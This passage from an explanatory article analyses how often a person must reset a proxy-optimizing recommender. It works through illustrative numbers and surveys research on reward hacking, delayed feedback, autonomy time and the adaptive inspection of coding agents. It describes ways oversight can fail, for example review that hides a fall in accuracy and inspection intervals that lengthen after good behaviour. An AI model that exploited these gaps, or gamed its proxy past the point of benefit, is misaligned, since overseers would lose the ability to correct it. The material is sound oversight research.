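Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take this to mean that the machine must not change the world too quickly for people to react. The person can repeat the procedure until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. The machine must also not interfere with the resets.

### How often to reset the recommender

The paper gives no starting state or speed for the recommender, so the numbers below are added for illustration. Each sensitivity is 1/(2s_i), which makes the scarcest attributes the most sensitive.

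| Attribute | Starting level | Sensitivity | In the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue | 2 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Engagement quality | 3 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Content diversity | 6 | 0.083 | No |
| Community well-being | √51, or 7.14 | 0.070 | No |

The squares add up to exactly 100, and total utility is 18.14. The proxy covers the two most sensitive attributes until one of them overtakes one of the others. Engagement and diversity are the closest pair, 3 apart. They would meet soonest if each moved 1.5 towards the other, a distance of 3/√2, or about 2.1. A machine that moves 0.5 per day needs at least 4.2 days to cover this, so the person needs to reset it about every four days.

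Theorem 3 requires small moves as well as the right order of sensitivities, but here the right order is enough. Raising an attribute from a to b uses b² − a² units of resources, or a + b per unit gained. As long as both proxy attributes stay below both omitted ones, each unit gained uses fewer resources than each unit lost frees, so the gains are larger than the losses.

An efficient machine could come close to this limit if all its gains in engagement came from reducing diversity. Without a reset, the result would be as follows.

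| Day | Engagement | Diversity | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 18.14 |
| 4 | 4.63 | 4.85 | 18.63 |
| 8.6 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 18.14 |
| 12 | 6.56 | 1.42 | 17.11 |

Utility peaks on day 4.3, when engagement and diversity are equal, and is back at its starting level on day 8.6.

The four-day interval applies only to the starting state. By day 4, engagement and diversity are just 0.22 apart. If the person kept the same two attributes in the proxy, the next reset would be due in less than eight hours. But ad revenue is still much scarcer than the rest, so the person could wait another 3.7 days if the proxy contained only ad revenue.

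### Comparison with delay and drift

The limits on tolerable delay also depend on a speed multiplied by a time, dv, which is the distance the target moves during one delay. But in that problem the target moves by itself and the learner tries to follow it, whereas here the person's values stay the same and the machine changes which attributes are scarce. Slowing the machine down is therefore as good as checking it more often, and a machine that works twice as fast needs resets twice as often.

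The person in this model also has much better information than the learner in the adversarial bounds. At every reset they see the exact level of every attribute, including community well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call extremely challenging to measure. If each measurement could be wrong by 0.5, the true gap between engagement and diversity might be 2 instead of 3, and the safe interval would fall to 2.8 days. With errors of 1.5, no interval would be safe. The same is true if feedback never reveals an attribute, as with the unseen losses discussed earlier.

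The guarantee also differs in that utility improves in each interval, but regret can still grow in proportion to time. With a proxy of at most two attributes, the guarantee ends when the three most sensitive attributes are equal. If well-being stays at 7.14, this happens when the other three are at 4.04 and the total is 19.27. The best total is 20, so a recommender that stopped there would lose 0.73 every day.

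Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee the best state only if the machine also leaves attributes omitted from the proxy unchanged. The state then converges to the optimum if the person puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy at each reset. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to make a machine avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

### If the person sees an old state

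The model has no observation delay, but it is easy to add one to the recommender. Suppose the person sees the state as it was some days ago. The machine has moved since then and will keep moving until the next reset, so the condition becomes

speed × (time between resets + delay) < r,

where r is now the distance from the state that the person saw. For the starting state above, the interval and the delay together must be less than 4.2 days. With a delay of one day, the person has to reset the machine about every three days. With a delay of five days, even constant resetting guarantees nothing, although a machine running at half speed would again be safe. If utility were not a simple sum, the new proxy might also value its attributes according to outdated levels of the others.

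Corrections can also overshoot, as the thermostat's did when reports were late. When engagement and diversity are nearly equal, a one-day delay lets the machine go half a unit too far before the person notices. This reduces total utility by only about 0.03, because utility is almost flat near the balance point. Delay can do more harm in other systems. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analyzes an institution that adjusts its repression of a population in response to old observations. Above a critical delay, the corrections produce oscillations or runaway change. The paper also cites a class of models in which delay does not affect stability, so the danger depends on the system.

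### Later models of proxies and correction

Much of the later theory of proxies is about limiting how far a machine optimizes and leaves out how quickly a person can correct it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues ran 30,400 simulations in small artificial environments. In 19.3% of them, optimizing a proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. They derive a rule that stops optimization before the true reward can fall, given a limit on how far the proxy's direction differs from that of the true reward. The rule prevented every such drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They suggest using it to decide when to collect more information about the true reward, but mostly leave this to future work.

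In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a highly capable agent with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. Under their conditions, the designer would need to supply an impractically large amount of information to make the objective safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities prevents catastrophe, and the limited agent can still produce value. They expect continually updating the objective to help, but leave open when this would be enough.

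*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) corrects the proxy repeatedly, starting with a reward function written by a person. An agent optimizes this function, people compare the agent's behavior with that of a reference policy, and the algorithm learns a correction from their preferences. In a simple setting, the total regret of a variant of this method grows more slowly than the number of rounds. But the agent fully optimizes the current proxy in every round, so the bound is stated in terms of the number of corrections and doesn't limit how far the agent may move between them.

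More frequent correction isn't always better in practice. In an experiment reported in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a small language model to summarize text and varied the number of training updates between retrainings of its reward model, which predicts human judgments. Shorter gaps looked better early in training, but longer gaps gave better results in the long run, possibly because another part of the training system needed time to adjust to each new reward model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no such adjustment period, so in theory the person loses nothing by resetting more often.

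Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives an explicit formula for how long an AI system can run without human intervention:

autonomy time = quality buffer / drift rate.

The buffer is the best quality the system can sustain, minus the required quality and a penalty for complex workflows. If the buffer is 0.2 and quality falls by 0.01 per day, the autonomy time is 20 days. As in Proposition 4, the speed of drift multiplied by time has to stay within a margin, but here the drift comes from changing conditions, not from optimizing a proxy. The formula gives only an average time. When quality fluctuates randomly around its downward trend, it falls below the standard before the average time in more than half of cases, so a person who waited the full 20 days would usually be too late.

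Azevedo also shows how review can hide the need for correction. If an agent is right in two thirds of cases and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, 90% of the final output is correct. If the agent's accuracy fell to 50%, 85% of the final output would still be correct. People who track only the corrected output would see less than a third of the decline in the agent's accuracy.

Reviewers' time can also limit the speed of correction. In one of Azevedo's examples, an agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the output they check, and the required quality is 80%, so reviewers must check at least 85% of the output. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models a service where the AI's reliability drifts and people can override only a limited number of decisions. The best policy passes more cases to people when reliability falls, but fewer when their backlog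 grows. Beyond a critical combination of workload and drift, no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing indefinitely.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has a more favorable result for late feedback. Its controller keeps average loss close to a target, and feedback that arrives up to D rounds late adds only a term of order D/(t + 1) after t rounds. With a delay of 100 rounds, that term is about 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. Unlike Proposition 4, this guarantee covers only the average and doesn't ensure improvement in every interval.

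The time between checks can also vary. *Cadence* (2026) describes a system that inspects coding agents at intervals. The system lengthens the next interval, up to a maximum, when an inspection leads only to light advice, and returns to the shortest interval after serious misbehavior. This saves effort when recent good behavior predicts future good behavior, but it would fail for the recommender. Total utility rises by almost half a point in the first four days, so such a rule would lengthen the interval, even though the safe interval for the same proxy has by then fallen from four days to less than eight hours.
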